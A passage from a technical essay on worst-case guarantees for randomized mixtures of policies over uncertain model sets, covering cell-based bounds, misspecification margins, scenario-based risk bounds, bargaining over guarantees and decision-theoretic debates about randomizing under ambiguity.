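R is at least the component bound, because a component's lowest value in a cell can't be below its lowest value in the whole of U. R is also at most the joint bound. The model in U that is worst for the mixture lies in some cell, and each component's lowest value in that cell is no higher than its value in this model. The cell's average is therefore no higher than the joint bound.

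Splitting a cell never lowers R. Each part contains only some of the cell's models, so each component's lowest value there is the same or higher, and so is the average of those values. R equals the component bound when there is a single cell and the joint bound when every model has its own cell.

For example, suppose a ferry docks by one of two manoeuvres, chosen by a fair coin toss, in an unknown current x between −1 and 1. The probabilities of docking safely are

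V₁(x) = 0.7 − 0.2x − 0.1x² and V₂(x) = 0.7 + 0.2x − 0.1x².

The first manoeuvre is worst at x = 1 and the second at x = −1, and both have a worst case of 0.4. The even mixture scores 0.7 − 0.1x², which is lowest at x = ±1, where it equals 0.6.

| Equal cells | Guarantee R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4000 |
| 2 | 0.5500 |
| 4 | 0.5875 |
| 8 | 0.5969 |
| 16 | 0.5992 |
| Joint bound | 0.6000 |

Two cells recover three quarters of the gap. In general, suppose there is a constant L such that each component's value differs by at most Ld between any two models at distance d. If no cell is wider than d, then R is within Ld of the joint bound.

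The verifier doesn't have to split every cell. Testing the mixture at x = 1 shows that the joint bound is at most 0.6. With four cells, the two in the middle have averages of 0.6375, which is above 0.6, so the worst model can't be in either of them and neither needs to be split. Skipping cells matters when many quantities are uncertain, because halving the range of each of 20 probabilities produces 1,048,576 cells, and halving each range again produces about a trillion. The problem is NP-hard, so no refinement scheme can be fast in every case unless P = NP.

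If U has an awkward shape, finding a component's lowest value within a cell may also be hard. The verifier can then enclose each cell in a rectangular set and, for stationary components, run robust dynamic programming on that set. Because the enclosure may include models outside U, the result can fall below the component bound while the cells are large, but it is still a valid lower bound and tightens as the cells shrink.

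The same method can also shorten certificates. With 10,000 models in 20 groups, a certificate could record a policy's lowest value in each group. This takes 20 numbers instead of 10,000 and usually preserves more of the gap than a single minimum.

### A search that stops too early

An optimisation program can search for the model in which the mixture does worst without using the cells, but any model it finds gives only an upper limit on the joint bound. If the search stops before it reaches the true minimum, the reported guarantee is too high.

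Mixtures are prone to this error even when the same search works for each component. Suppose a program starts with no current, x = 0, and moves in whichever direction lowers the ferry's chance of docking safely. It moves to x = 1 for the first manoeuvre and x = −1 for the second, and correctly reports 0.4 for both. For the mixture, the two slopes at x = 0 are −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel, so the program finds no direction that lowers the chance and stops. It reports 0.7 when the true worst case is 0.6, so a ferry line that had to guarantee 0.65 would wrongly pass.

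A similar problem arose in research on image classifiers. One proposed defence against maliciously altered images was to pick one of several neural networks at random for each image, and tests with a standard gradient-based attack suggested that this made classifiers much more robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack could miss harmful alterations. Under a stronger attack, the random ensembles were more vulnerable than single networks trained to resist such alterations. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares a lottery with the average of its own components, not with the best network available.

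Starting the search from many points makes an early stop less likely but doesn't rule it out. A verifier can instead report two numbers, a floor from the cells and a ceiling from the worst model the search has found. For the ferry with four cells, the floor is 0.5875 and the ceiling is 0.6, and only the floor is a guarantee.

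## When the true world is not in the model set

Every bound so far is guaranteed only for the models in U. If the true world isn't among them, the bounds may fail, and a mixture's joint bound fails before its component bound does.

The two policies from the earlier example score 0.99 and 0.90 in model A, and 0.90 and 0.99 in model B. Their even mixture has a joint bound of 0.945 and a component bound of 0.90. If the true world is a model D that the modellers left out, and both policies score 0.90 in D, the mixture also scores 0.90. The joint bound is then too high by 0.045, but the component bound still holds.

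The component bound still holds because it is also the worst case when each component can face a different model from U. In D, policy 1 does as badly as in B and policy 2 does as badly as in A. No model in U has this combination, but the component bound allows for it. The joint bound holds only if the two bad outcomes never occur together in the true world either.

Such combinations are easy to overlook. In the delivery example, a modeller might list a flood on each road but forget a storm that floods both. The average of the floors remains valid, but randomising no longer provides extra protection.

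To see exactly when each bound fails, subtract the component bound from the mixture's value in the true world M*:

Σ wᵢ · [ V(πᵢ, M*) − min over M in U of V(πᵢ, M) ].

The component bound holds if this sum is at least zero, but the joint bound holds only if the sum is at least as large as the gap.

| True world | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Even mixture | Joint bound of 0.945 | Component bound of 0.90 |
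|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | fails | holds |
| E | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.92 | fails | holds |
| F | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | fails | fails |

In E, policy 2 falls below its own floor, but policy 1 does well enough to make up for it. In F, policy 1 does so much worse than in any listed model that both bounds fail.

Both bounds can also fail when the true world lies between the listed models. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, where the system earns 1 whenever the state doesn't change, the two extreme tables give returns of 9 and 10, but a blend of them gives 4.99. A verifier who listed only the extremes would certify a return of 9 for every component and every mixture.

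### Margins for small errors

If the true world is close to some model in U, a verifier can subtract a safety margin from the guarantee and keep the rest. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose U contains a model M that has the same starting-state distribution as the true world, and whose next-state distribution is within total variation distance ε of the true one for every state and action.

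Suppose a policy runs in the true world and in M side by side, with the two runs sharing random numbers wherever possible. While their histories match, the policy picks the same action in both, and the next states agree with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs are therefore still identical after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, which is at least 1 − Hε. So the probability of a safe run is at most Hε lower in the true world than in M. With 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.01.

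Dalrymple and colleagues give a special case in which a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The specification then holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a matching result for state distributions. Under the same policy, the true and modelled distributions after t steps overlap by at least (1 − ε)ᵗ.

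For discounted returns, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. No state can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ε in the next state changes the expected future return by at most γε/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every step, and discounting the repeated errors adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The total margin is

γε / (1 − γ)².

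This is the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. (If rewards also depend on the next state, the γ in the numerator disappears.)

Both margins apply unchanged to mixtures. Write m for the margin. Every component loses at most m relative to the same model M, so

If the true world M* is not in the model set, the mixture still has a guarantee when some model M in the set is close enough to M* that each policy's value is at most m lower in M* than in M. Since the weights wᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1, Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, M*) ≥ Σ wᵢ [ V(πᵢ, M) − m ] = Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, M) − m ≥ joint bound − m, where the joint bound is a lower bound on the mixture's value across every model in the set.

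The number of components makes no difference, because ε describes the world, not the policies. The argument also covers a world that changes during the run or reacts to the draw, provided it always stays within ε of M.

The verifier can subtract the margin from a bound computed over U only if a single model in U is close to the true world in every state. If the true world resembles model A in some states and model B in others, it is close only to the rectangular hull of U, so the verifier has to subtract the margin from a bound computed over that hull.

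In the opening example, D can't differ from A and B by only a small modeling error. Policy 1 scores 0.99 in A and 0.90 in D, and policy 2 scores 0.99 in B and 0.90 in D. If the task has ten steps, D must differ from each of A and B by at least 0.009 at some state and action. A verifier who allowed for errors of that size would subtract a margin of 0.09 from the joint bound and certify only 0.855. After the margin is subtracted, the joint bound exceeds the plain component bound only if the margin is smaller than the original gap between the two bounds.

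### How tight the margins are

The simple discounted margin can exceed the largest possible return, because it lets the model misplace a further ε of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything. Lobel and Parr track the remaining overlap instead and obtain

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| γ | ε | Highest possible return | Simple margin | Lobel and Parr's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
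| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the simple margin's dependence on the horizon and the error cannot be improved. That is true only for small errors. Lobel and Parr show that the simple margin is the best linear approximation as the error shrinks to zero, but the last two rows show that the margins are far apart when ε is at least 1 − γ.

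Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller margin works in general. The system earns 1 per step in one state and nothing in the other. In the model, it never leaves its current state. In the true world, it slips from the good state to the bad one with probability ε at every step and never returns. The slip acts like a heavier discount, and the loss exactly equals their margin.

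In many tasks, the return falls by less than the simple margin. In the running example with the two buttons and γ = 0.9, suppose the working button fails in 1% of presses. The simple margin is 0.90, but the even mixture's return falls only from 2.37 to 2.34, because a failed press loses only one reward and the process then returns to s₀ as usual. A verifier who knows this about the task can get a better guarantee by adding the nearby tables to U and recomputing the bound. The recomputed bound is never below the old one minus the margin, though it may take much longer to calculate.

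### Tiny errors without a time limit

The margin Hε grows with the length of the run, and no margin is useful for a system that must never fail. Suppose a controller makes one decision per second and has zero probability of ever failing under every model in its set. In the true world, each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, for a reason nobody modelled.

| Running time | Probability of no failure, according to the models | True probability |
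|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 0.917 |
| 30 days | 1 | 0.075 |
| 1 year | 1 | about 0.00000000000002 |

A smaller chance of failure, ε, delays the decline in the probability of having avoided failure, but the true probability of never failing is still 0 for any ε above zero. No margin that shrinks with ε can therefore be correct. If the same unmodelled failure can occur under every component, the mixture's joint and component bounds both fall from 1 to 0.

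Discounting avoids the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. The problem also doesn't arise if the task ends on its own. If a run under component πᵢ lasts Tᵢ steps on average in model M, the true and modelled runs separate before the end with probability at most εTᵢ, so the mixture's margin is ε Σ wᵢTᵢ. For example, if a warehouse robot needs 40 steps on average to make a delivery and ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.004, even with no fixed limit on delivery time.

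Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the danger where feasible. For a system that runs indefinitely, such a model would include a small chance of failure at every step, so only a guarantee for a stated period would be possible.

### Model sets estimated from data

When a team estimates U from data, an unrepresentative sample can leave the true world out of U. Statisticians therefore construct a *confidence set*, using a method whose output contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ.

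In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) put an interval around the observed frequency of each transition and divide the permitted probability of error equally among the unknown transitions. If a task had 1,000 unknown transitions and a total permitted error probability of 0.0001, each interval could have at most a one in ten million chance of missing the true value. More data narrows the intervals but doesn't change the stated confidence.

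If all components share one confidence set, no correction for the number of components is necessary. If the set contains the true model, every component's floor and every mixture's joint bound are valid. The designers may look at the set before choosing the components and weights that do best on it. The confidence is still 1 − δ, because the guarantees can fail only if the set misses the true model.

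The situation changes if separate teams certify the components using separate confidence sets, with error rates δ₁, …, δₙ. All the sets contain the true model with probability at least

1 − Σ δᵢ,

since the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their chances. When they all do, the true model lies in their overlap, so the parties can compute a joint bound over the overlap, with this confidence. The average of the separately certified floors is also valid.

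The chance that the policy actually drawn has a faulty certificate is much lower. If the weights don't depend on the data, it is at most

Σ wᵢδᵢ.

With five components and an error rate of 1% each, there is at most a 5% chance that at least one certificate is wrong, and at most a 1% chance that the draw lands on a component whose set misses the true model. The 5% bound applies to claims about the whole lottery, and the 1% bound to the policy that runs. If values lie between 0 and 1 and one component's floor is wrong, the mixture's average can fall below the component bound by at most that component's weight.

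The 1% figure no longer applies if the designers favour the component with the highest certified floor. Misleading data sometimes produce a high floor, so this rule tends to select components with faulty certificates. In the worst case, the chance of drawing one rises to 5%. The 95% figure still holds because it covers all five certificates, whatever the weights.

### Weights tuned on sampled worlds

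Sometimes U is a random sample of worlds. A drone operator could record the wind on 200 days, build a model for each day, and look for the lottery with the best worst case over the 200 models. Tomorrow's wind will almost certainly not match any of them. The *risk* is the probability that tomorrow's world gives a lower value than the guarantee.

If a mixture is chosen before anyone sees the sample and its risk is more than ε, the chance that it meets the guarantee in all N sampled worlds is less than (1 − ε)^N. So if it meets the guarantee in all 200 worlds in a sample, its risk is at most 5.6%, with an error probability of 0.00001.

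Tuning the weights on the same 200 worlds makes the minimum look better than it should, because the weights adapt to the particular worlds in the sample. The *scenario approach*, a branch of optimisation theory, corrects for this. As Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, it replaces an infinite number of constraints with a finite random sample of them and bounds the chance that the solution violates one it hasn't seen. For a lottery over n fixed components, a standard theorem gives a risk of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where

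β = Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i}

and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. In the drone example, the bound rises from 5.6% for fixed weights to 6.9% for tuned weights on two components and 9.9% for tuned weights on five. The price of tuning is modest as long as the list of components is short and doesn't itself come from the sample.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, also choose the policies themselves from the sample. Their risk bound depends on the number of *support samples*, meaning samples whose removal would change the solution. For the best mixture, these are the worlds to which the least favourable prior gives positive probability. For a per-step policy, they are the worlds in which its success probability equals the guarantee. The theorem assumes that the solution is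 unique and that the support samples alone would produce it.

The experiments used 200 sampled worlds and an error probability of 0.00001. At each of the toy task's two decision points, the system can move ahead one state or try to jump two, with unknown chances of success. The drone must fly through a valley with uncertain winds. The "interval model" is a cautious method that takes the worst probability for each transition separately.

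| Task | Method | Guaranteed success probability | Bound on risk | Measured risk | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Mixture | 0.325 | 0.147 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Toy | Per-step policy | 0.325 | 0.366 | 0.003 | 8.95 |
| Drone, even winds | Per-step policy | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 85,719 |
| Drone, even winds | Interval model | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 238 |

On the toy task, the mixture and the per-step policy have the same guarantee and the same measured risk, but the mixture has a much lower certified risk. On every other task, the search for the best mixture ran out of time because it has to consider every deterministic policy, and even the smallest of these tasks has about 10⁴⁶. The gain from using a mixture was also small in a second run on the toy task, where the best mixture guaranteed 0.333 and the best single deterministic policy guaranteed 0.329.

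The interval model's guarantee for the drone is low because the model ignores links between transitions. As Rickard and colleagues point out, wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. They also tested an earlier method that computes a new policy for each world and needs that world's parameters during the flight. Its guaranteed success probability for the drone was 0.301, but when it used the parameters of a different sampled world, the success probability fell below that guarantee in 75% of cases.

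The guarantee for per-step policies refers to the optimal policy, but Rickard and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm finds it, although the algorithm came close on a small test. They also warn that policies with unlimited memory would do best on the sampled worlds but might overfit to them.

### Checking on fresh worlds

Schnitzer and colleagues avoid the correction for tuning by using one group of sampled worlds to choose the policy and another to verify it. They also drop the assumption that the sampled worlds are fully known. For each verification world, they observe up to a million runs, build a confidence set, and compute the policy's lowest value over that set. The guarantee is the minimum of these values.

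With hundreds of confidence sets, one or two could easily miss their true world. Requiring every set to be correct would greatly reduce the overall confidence, so the proof allows a few to be wrong, which raises the risk bound slightly. Most of the experiments used 300 verification worlds and had a risk bound of 2.7% with 99% confidence. If the 300 worlds had been known exactly, the bound would have been about 1.5%.

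For a drone task, the method guaranteed a success probability of 0.710, and the policy's true minimum over the sampled worlds was 0.711. The policy fell below the guarantee on 0.3% of 1,000 new worlds. Designers can raise the guarantee by ignoring the worst worlds in the sample, but this increases the risk. Leaving out five worlds raises the risk bound to 5.2%, and leaving out ten raises it to 7.5%.

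The theorem doesn't depend on how the designers found the policy, so it applies to mixtures too. When a mixture's exact worst case is too hard to compute, the verifier can use the cell method, treating each verification world as one cell. Each world's confidence set applies to all the components, so the verifier again doesn't need to correct for the number of components.

A risk bound doesn't limit how badly the policy does in the worlds where it misses the guarantee. Even if the drone always fails in those worlds, its overall chance of success in a fresh world is at least 0.973 × 0.710 ≈ 0.69. Both bounds require fresh worlds to come from the same distribution as the sample. If the operator recorded the wind only in summer, the bounds don't extend to winter.

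### A penalty for distance from the model set

The plain worst case gives full weight to every model in U and none to any other, however close. In economics, *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less abrupt rule for someone who has several scientific models, for instance of the climate, and suspects that none of them is correct. Under this rule, the person also considers models with no scientific motivation, but gives them less weight the further they are from the scientific ones. The paper calls these extra models a "protective belt".

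In the notation used here, the score of a policy is

W(π) = min over all models M of [ V(π, M) + c(M, U) ],

where c(M, U) is the distance from M to the nearest model in U. It is zero if M is in U and positive otherwise. Nature may choose any model, but it pays a penalty for leaving U. If the penalty outside U is infinite, W is the ordinary worst-case value. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their family of rules, only this extreme case is "misspecification neutral", meaning that it always prefers an option that does at least as well in every listed model. By this standard, someone who relies on the joint bound shows no concern that U might be incomplete.

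The inequality for mixtures survives. For any model M,

Σ wᵢ V(πᵢ, M) + c(M, U) = Σ wᵢ [ V(πᵢ, M) + c(M, U) ] ≥ Σ wᵢ W(πᵢ).

The first step holds because the weights add up to 1, so the mixture has the same penalty as each component. The right-hand side doesn't depend on M, so the mixture's score is at least the weighted average of the components' scores.

In the opening example, suppose model D has a penalty of 0.02. Each policy still scores 0.90, because it reaches that value in A or B. The mixture scores 0.945 in both A and B and 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 in D, so its penalised score is 0.92. The mixture's advantage over each policy shrinks from 0.045 to 0.02. The advantage would disappear if D had no penalty, and D would have no effect if its penalty were 0.045 or more.

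The penalised score is not itself a floor, since the mixture really does score 0.90 in D. But the definition implies that

V(π, M) ≥ W(π) − c(M, U)

for every model M, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the world moves away from U. The error margins are a special case. If the penalty for a world at distance ε is Hε, a model outside U can never lower the score of an H-step safety probability, and W equals the ordinary worst-case value.

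The most convenient penalty is a constant λ times the relative entropy, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A lower λ means more fear of misspecification. An earlier version by Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) gives a formula that uses only the models in U. For a policy with safety probability v in a model, the penalised score in that model is

−λ log( v e^(−1/λ) + 1 − v ),

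and the overall score is the lowest over U. A policy with a floor of 0.90 scores 0.895 when λ = 10, 0.84 when λ = 1 and 0.23 when λ = 0.1. As λ grows without limit, the score approaches 0.90. Nothing in the theory says which λ is right, so people who fear misspecification to different degrees will give the same policy different scores.

A relative entropy penalty also gives no protection against failures that every model in U rules out. The penalty is infinite for any world in which something happens that the listed model rules out. If every model in U gives a policy a safety probability of exactly 1, the formula therefore gives a score of 1 for every λ, even if the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way nobody modelled. A penalty that uses total variation distance would protect against such a failure.

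A mixture's score also depends on whether nature can distort the random draw that selects the policy. In the paper's framework it can't, because only the model of the world is in doubt. Suppose that U contains only model A, λ is 1, and an analyst applies the formula to the whole run, including the coin toss. The two policies score 0.983 and 0.841, an average of 0.912, but the even mixture scores only 0.910. The inequality fails because nature can now shift the odds of the toss toward the worse policy. To keep the inequality, the analyst has to treat those odds as certain and apply the penalty only to the model of the world.

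## What parties to a lottery can rely on before and after the draw

Two parties, A and B, share one AI system and must agree on its policy. They have two verified policies, π₁ and π₂, and two candidate models, M₁ and M₂. Each party has its own specification, and the table gives the probability that the system meets each one.

| | M₁ | M₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value for π₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
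| A's value for π₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B's value for π₁ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B's value for π₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each party can secure 0.45 in either model without an agreement. Neither policy guarantees both parties that much, because π₁ guarantees B only 0.3 and π₂ guarantees A only 0.3.

The worst cases suggest that a lottery wouldn't help either. If it picks π₁ with probability w, A's component bound is 0.3 + 0.2w and B's is 0.6 − 0.3w. A's reaches 0.45 only when w is at least 0.75, and B's only when w is at most 0.5, so no w brings both bounds to 0.45.

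In both models, an even lottery gives A 0.60 and B 0.55, so both do better than they would alone.

| Probability of π₁ | A: component bound | A: joint bound | B: component bound | B: joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every lottery with w between 0.25 and 0.70 guarantees both parties at least 0.45. Negotiators who exchanged only worst-case values would have broken off talks even though a good deal was available.

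### Bargaining over guarantees

John Nash's theory of bargaining starts from a fallback and the set of payoff pairs the parties can reach. It requires this set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its pairs. Lotteries make a set of expected payoffs convex because expected payoffs are linear in the weights. Guarantees aren't linear, so their convexity needs a separate proof.

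Let w now stand for the whole list of weights, and let g_A(w) be A's joint bound. Take two lists, w and w′, and a number λ between 0 and 1. In any model, the lottery with weights λw + (1 − λ)w′ is worth λ times the value of the first lottery plus 1 − λ times the value of the second. Those two values are at least g_A(w) and g_A(w′). This holds in every model, including the worst one, so

g_A(λw + (1 − λ)w′) ≥ λ g_A(w) + (1 − λ) g_A(w′).

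In other words, A's guarantee is concave in the weights, and the same proof works for B.

Let G be the set of pairs (x, y) such that some lottery guarantees A at least x and B at least y. Suppose the lottery with weights w achieves (x, y) and the one with weights w′ achieves (x′, y′). Each party's guarantee is concave in the weights, so for any λ between 0 and 1, the weights λw + (1 − λ)w′ guarantee A at least λx + (1 − λ)x′ and B at least λy + (1 − λ)y′. G therefore contains every weighted average of the two pairs, which means it is convex.

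The words "at least" here assume what economists call free disposal, meaning that a party may settle for less than it could have. In the example, π₁ alone guarantees the pair (0.50, 0.30) and π₂ alone guarantees (0.30, 0.60). No lottery has guarantees of exactly (0.40, 0.45), the average of the two, but the even lottery guarantees both parties more.

Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Here the product rises until w = 0.5, and after that both guarantees fall. The solution is therefore the even lottery, which gives A a gain of 0.15 and B a gain of 0.10.

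The parties don't need a common unit of value, because rescaling one party's values doesn't change Nash's solution. But each party must use one scale for its own values across all the models, for the reason *Multi-Environment POMDPs* gives about experts' rewards.

### Different worst models and different model sets

At any weight other than 0.5, the two parties have different worst models. With w = 0.4, A gets 0.54 in M₁ and 0.62 in M₂, while B gets 0.60 in M₁ and 0.56 in M₂. Their guarantees are 0.54 and 0.56, but neither model gives both amounts at once. The guaranteed total is therefore the minimum of the parties' combined values in each model, which is 1.14, rather than the sum of their guarantees, which is 1.10.

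The value of a party's fallback may also depend on the model. If A's fallback were worth 0.45 in M₁ and 0.75 in M₂, the even lottery would still raise A's guarantee from 0.45 to 0.60, but if M₂ were true, A would be 0.15 worse off than with its fallback. A party that wants to be sure it won't regret signing should compare the lottery with its fallback in each model.

Parties who disagree about the world can each compute a guarantee over their own model set. The set G is still convex, because the proof applies to each party's guarantee separately. However, the resulting deal may rest on a mistake. Suppose A considers only M₁ possible and B only M₂. Nash's solution then picks π₁ with probability 0.875. Both are content, since A expects 0.825 and B expects about 0.51, but they can't both be right. If M₁ is true, B gets only 0.3625, less than its fallback.

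The cautious remedy is to use every model that either party takes seriously. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* collects the models of disagreeing experts for the same purpose, without ranking the experts. In the example, pooling the models gives the even lottery again. Both guarantees then hold as long as at least one party's original set contains the true model. However, a party can lower everyone's guarantees by proposing a far-fetched model, and it may have a strategic reason to do so. Using only the models that both parties accept would give higher guarantees, but those would hold only if both sets contained the true model, which is impossible here because the sets have no model in common.

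### When the result is known

If the parties agree to the even lottery and it picks π₁, B's guarantee drops from 0.55 before the draw to 0.30 after it, below the 0.45 B could have secured alone.

| | A's guarantee | B's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| After a draw of π₁ | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After a draw of π₂ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average after the draw | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The last row contains the component bounds. In general, a party's component bound is its average guarantee after the draw, because its guarantee after a draw of πᵢ is its worst-case value for πᵢ, and the lottery picks πᵢ with probability wᵢ. The gap between the joint and component bounds is therefore how much a party's guarantee falls, on average, when it learns the result.

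A's position is stranger than B's because A's guarantee falls even when the lottery picks the policy A prefers. Someone who assigned each model a single probability could not lose expected value under both results, because their expected value after the draw would, on average, equal their expected value before it. A's worst model is M₂ under π₁ and M₁ under π₂, so A's guarantee can fall either way.

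By contrast, learning which model is true before the draw can't push the lottery's value below the guarantee, because the lottery is worth at least the joint bound in every model. If the parties learned that M₂ was true, they might still want to renegotiate, but only because π₂ would give them 0.7 and 0.6 in that model, which is more than either would get from the lottery.

If either party can walk away after the draw, the agreement is worthless, because B leaves if π₁ is drawn and A leaves if π₂ is drawn. Both then end up with 0.45, whatever the lottery's weights were. This assumes that each party judges the drawn policy by its worst case. A party that assigned a single probability to M₁ might stay. B, for instance, would accept π₁ if that probability were 0.25 or less.

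### Raiffa's coin and the maxmin rule

Economists have argued about whether such a gain is real since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this, because if red has a probability below ½, black must have one above ½. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion or uncertainty aversion.

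Howard Raiffa replied that tossing a fair coin makes the second urn as good a bet as the first. Someone who bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails has a ½ chance of naming the right colour, whichever colour is drawn.

Here, the colours are the models and the two bets are the policies. Each bet has a worst case of 0, so the component bound is 0, while the joint bound is ½. Raiffa argues that the joint bound is the correct value of the lottery.

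In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case approach a foundation in terms of preferences. They consider a person choosing between *acts*, where an act specifies a lottery over outcomes for each possible state of the world. They prove that a short list of conditions on the person's preferences is equivalent to the *maxmin rule*. Under this rule, the person has a set C of probability distributions over states and ranks each act f by

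min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ],

where u measures how good an outcome is. If the states are the models in U and C contains every distribution over them, this is the worst-case value over U. A narrower C gives less pessimistic guarantees and a smaller gap. If A were sure that M₁ had a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, its component bound for the even lottery would rise from 0.40 to 0.56, while its joint bound would stay at 0.60.

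Two of their conditions produce the inequality between the bounds:

- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two acts, mixing them state by state is at least as good as either.
- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

Party A's component bound follows from uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Policy π₁ is the act (0.9, 0.5), worth 0.5, and π₂ is (0.3, 0.7), worth 0.3. Adding 0.2 to π₂ in both states gives (0.5, 0.9), which is also worth 0.5. Since π₁ and the shifted act are equally good, uncertainty aversion implies that an even mixture of them is worth at least 0.5. The shift adds 0.1 to that mixture in both states, and certainty independence lets us subtract it. The mixture of the original acts is therefore worth at least 0.4, which is A's component bound. Its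 actual value is 0.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler use the same shift in their general proof.

This doesn't settle the argument about Raiffa's coin. In their framework, mixing two acts means the state is settled first and the outcome is then drawn by chance. The axiom doesn't cover someone who tosses a coin first and then faces the unknown state.

### Tossing the coin before or after the uncertainty resolves

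Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, describes two ways to evaluate Raiffa's coin. One can work out the chance of winning for each possible ball colour, which is always ½. Or one can look at each result of the toss. After heads, the person holds a bet on red with unknown odds, and after tails, a bet on black with unknown odds, so the toss seems to have removed none of the uncertainty. Saito considers both legitimate and thinks the second makes more sense for someone who believes the colour is settled after the toss.

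The first evaluation gives the joint bound, and the second gives the component bound. Saito's formula allows for anything in between. With fixed weights, a lottery is worth

δ · (joint bound) + (1 − δ) · (component bound),

where δ, a number from 0 to 1, is how strongly the person believes that randomising removes the uncertainty. Raiffa takes δ to be 1. In the bargaining example, the even lottery is worth 0.40 + 0.20δ to A and 0.45 + 0.10δ to B, so both accept it if A's δ is at least 0.25. They needn't be fully convinced by Raiffa to reach a deal.

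Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, had already found that the answer depends on how one models the coin. If chance acts after the state, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an uncertainty-averse person may strictly prefer to randomise. If the coin's result is instead part of the state of the world, alongside the colour of the ball, that strict preference disappears. (The exception is a person who prefers one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.)

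*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, by Ke and Zhang (2020), offers an intermediate case. Nature chooses a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions, before the person moves, and it picks one distribution from that scenario afterwards. Randomising protects against the first choice but not the second. If each scenario is a group C_k of models, the lottery's value is

min over k of Σ wᵢ · min over M in C_k of V(πᵢ, M).

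This formula is the same as the verifier's bound R for a model set split into cells, except that the cells now represent what is already settled rather than a computational shortcut. The lottery's value therefore lies between the component and joint bounds, as R does. For example, suppose M₁ or M₂ is already true, but some later event could lower the success probability of whichever policy is running by up to 0.05. The even lottery then guarantees A a success probability of 0.55, because it protects A against not knowing which model is true but not against the later event.

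Akita and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* that randomising beforehand can do harm. In their example, someone who knows neither Athens nor Beijing tosses a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. The bet is uncertain whichever way the coin lands, and evaluating the toss beforehand means considering both cities instead of one.

In this model, a person can narrow the set of plausible distributions before evaluating a lottery, subject to a penalty, but must use the same set for every bet in it. In one example, two opposite bets are worth ½ each, but an even lottery between them is worth only ¼, because the set that raises the value of one bet lowers the value of the other. If the person has only one set to choose from, the lottery is worth exactly the component bound.

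Some of this disagreement is about a factual question, whether the true model can depend on the draw. If the model is already fixed, like the mass of an aircraft, or is settled later without being influenced by the draw, the even lottery meets B's specification with probability 0.55 in every model, whatever B's attitude to uncertainty. If the true model can depend on the draw, the component bound is exact.

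Which guarantee is more useful depends on the party. Someone who must defend the chosen policy in public after the draw may care more about that policy's own worst case than about an average that includes a policy nobody ran. For that person, the component bound is the more appropriate figure because it covers the chosen policy alone.

### Commitment

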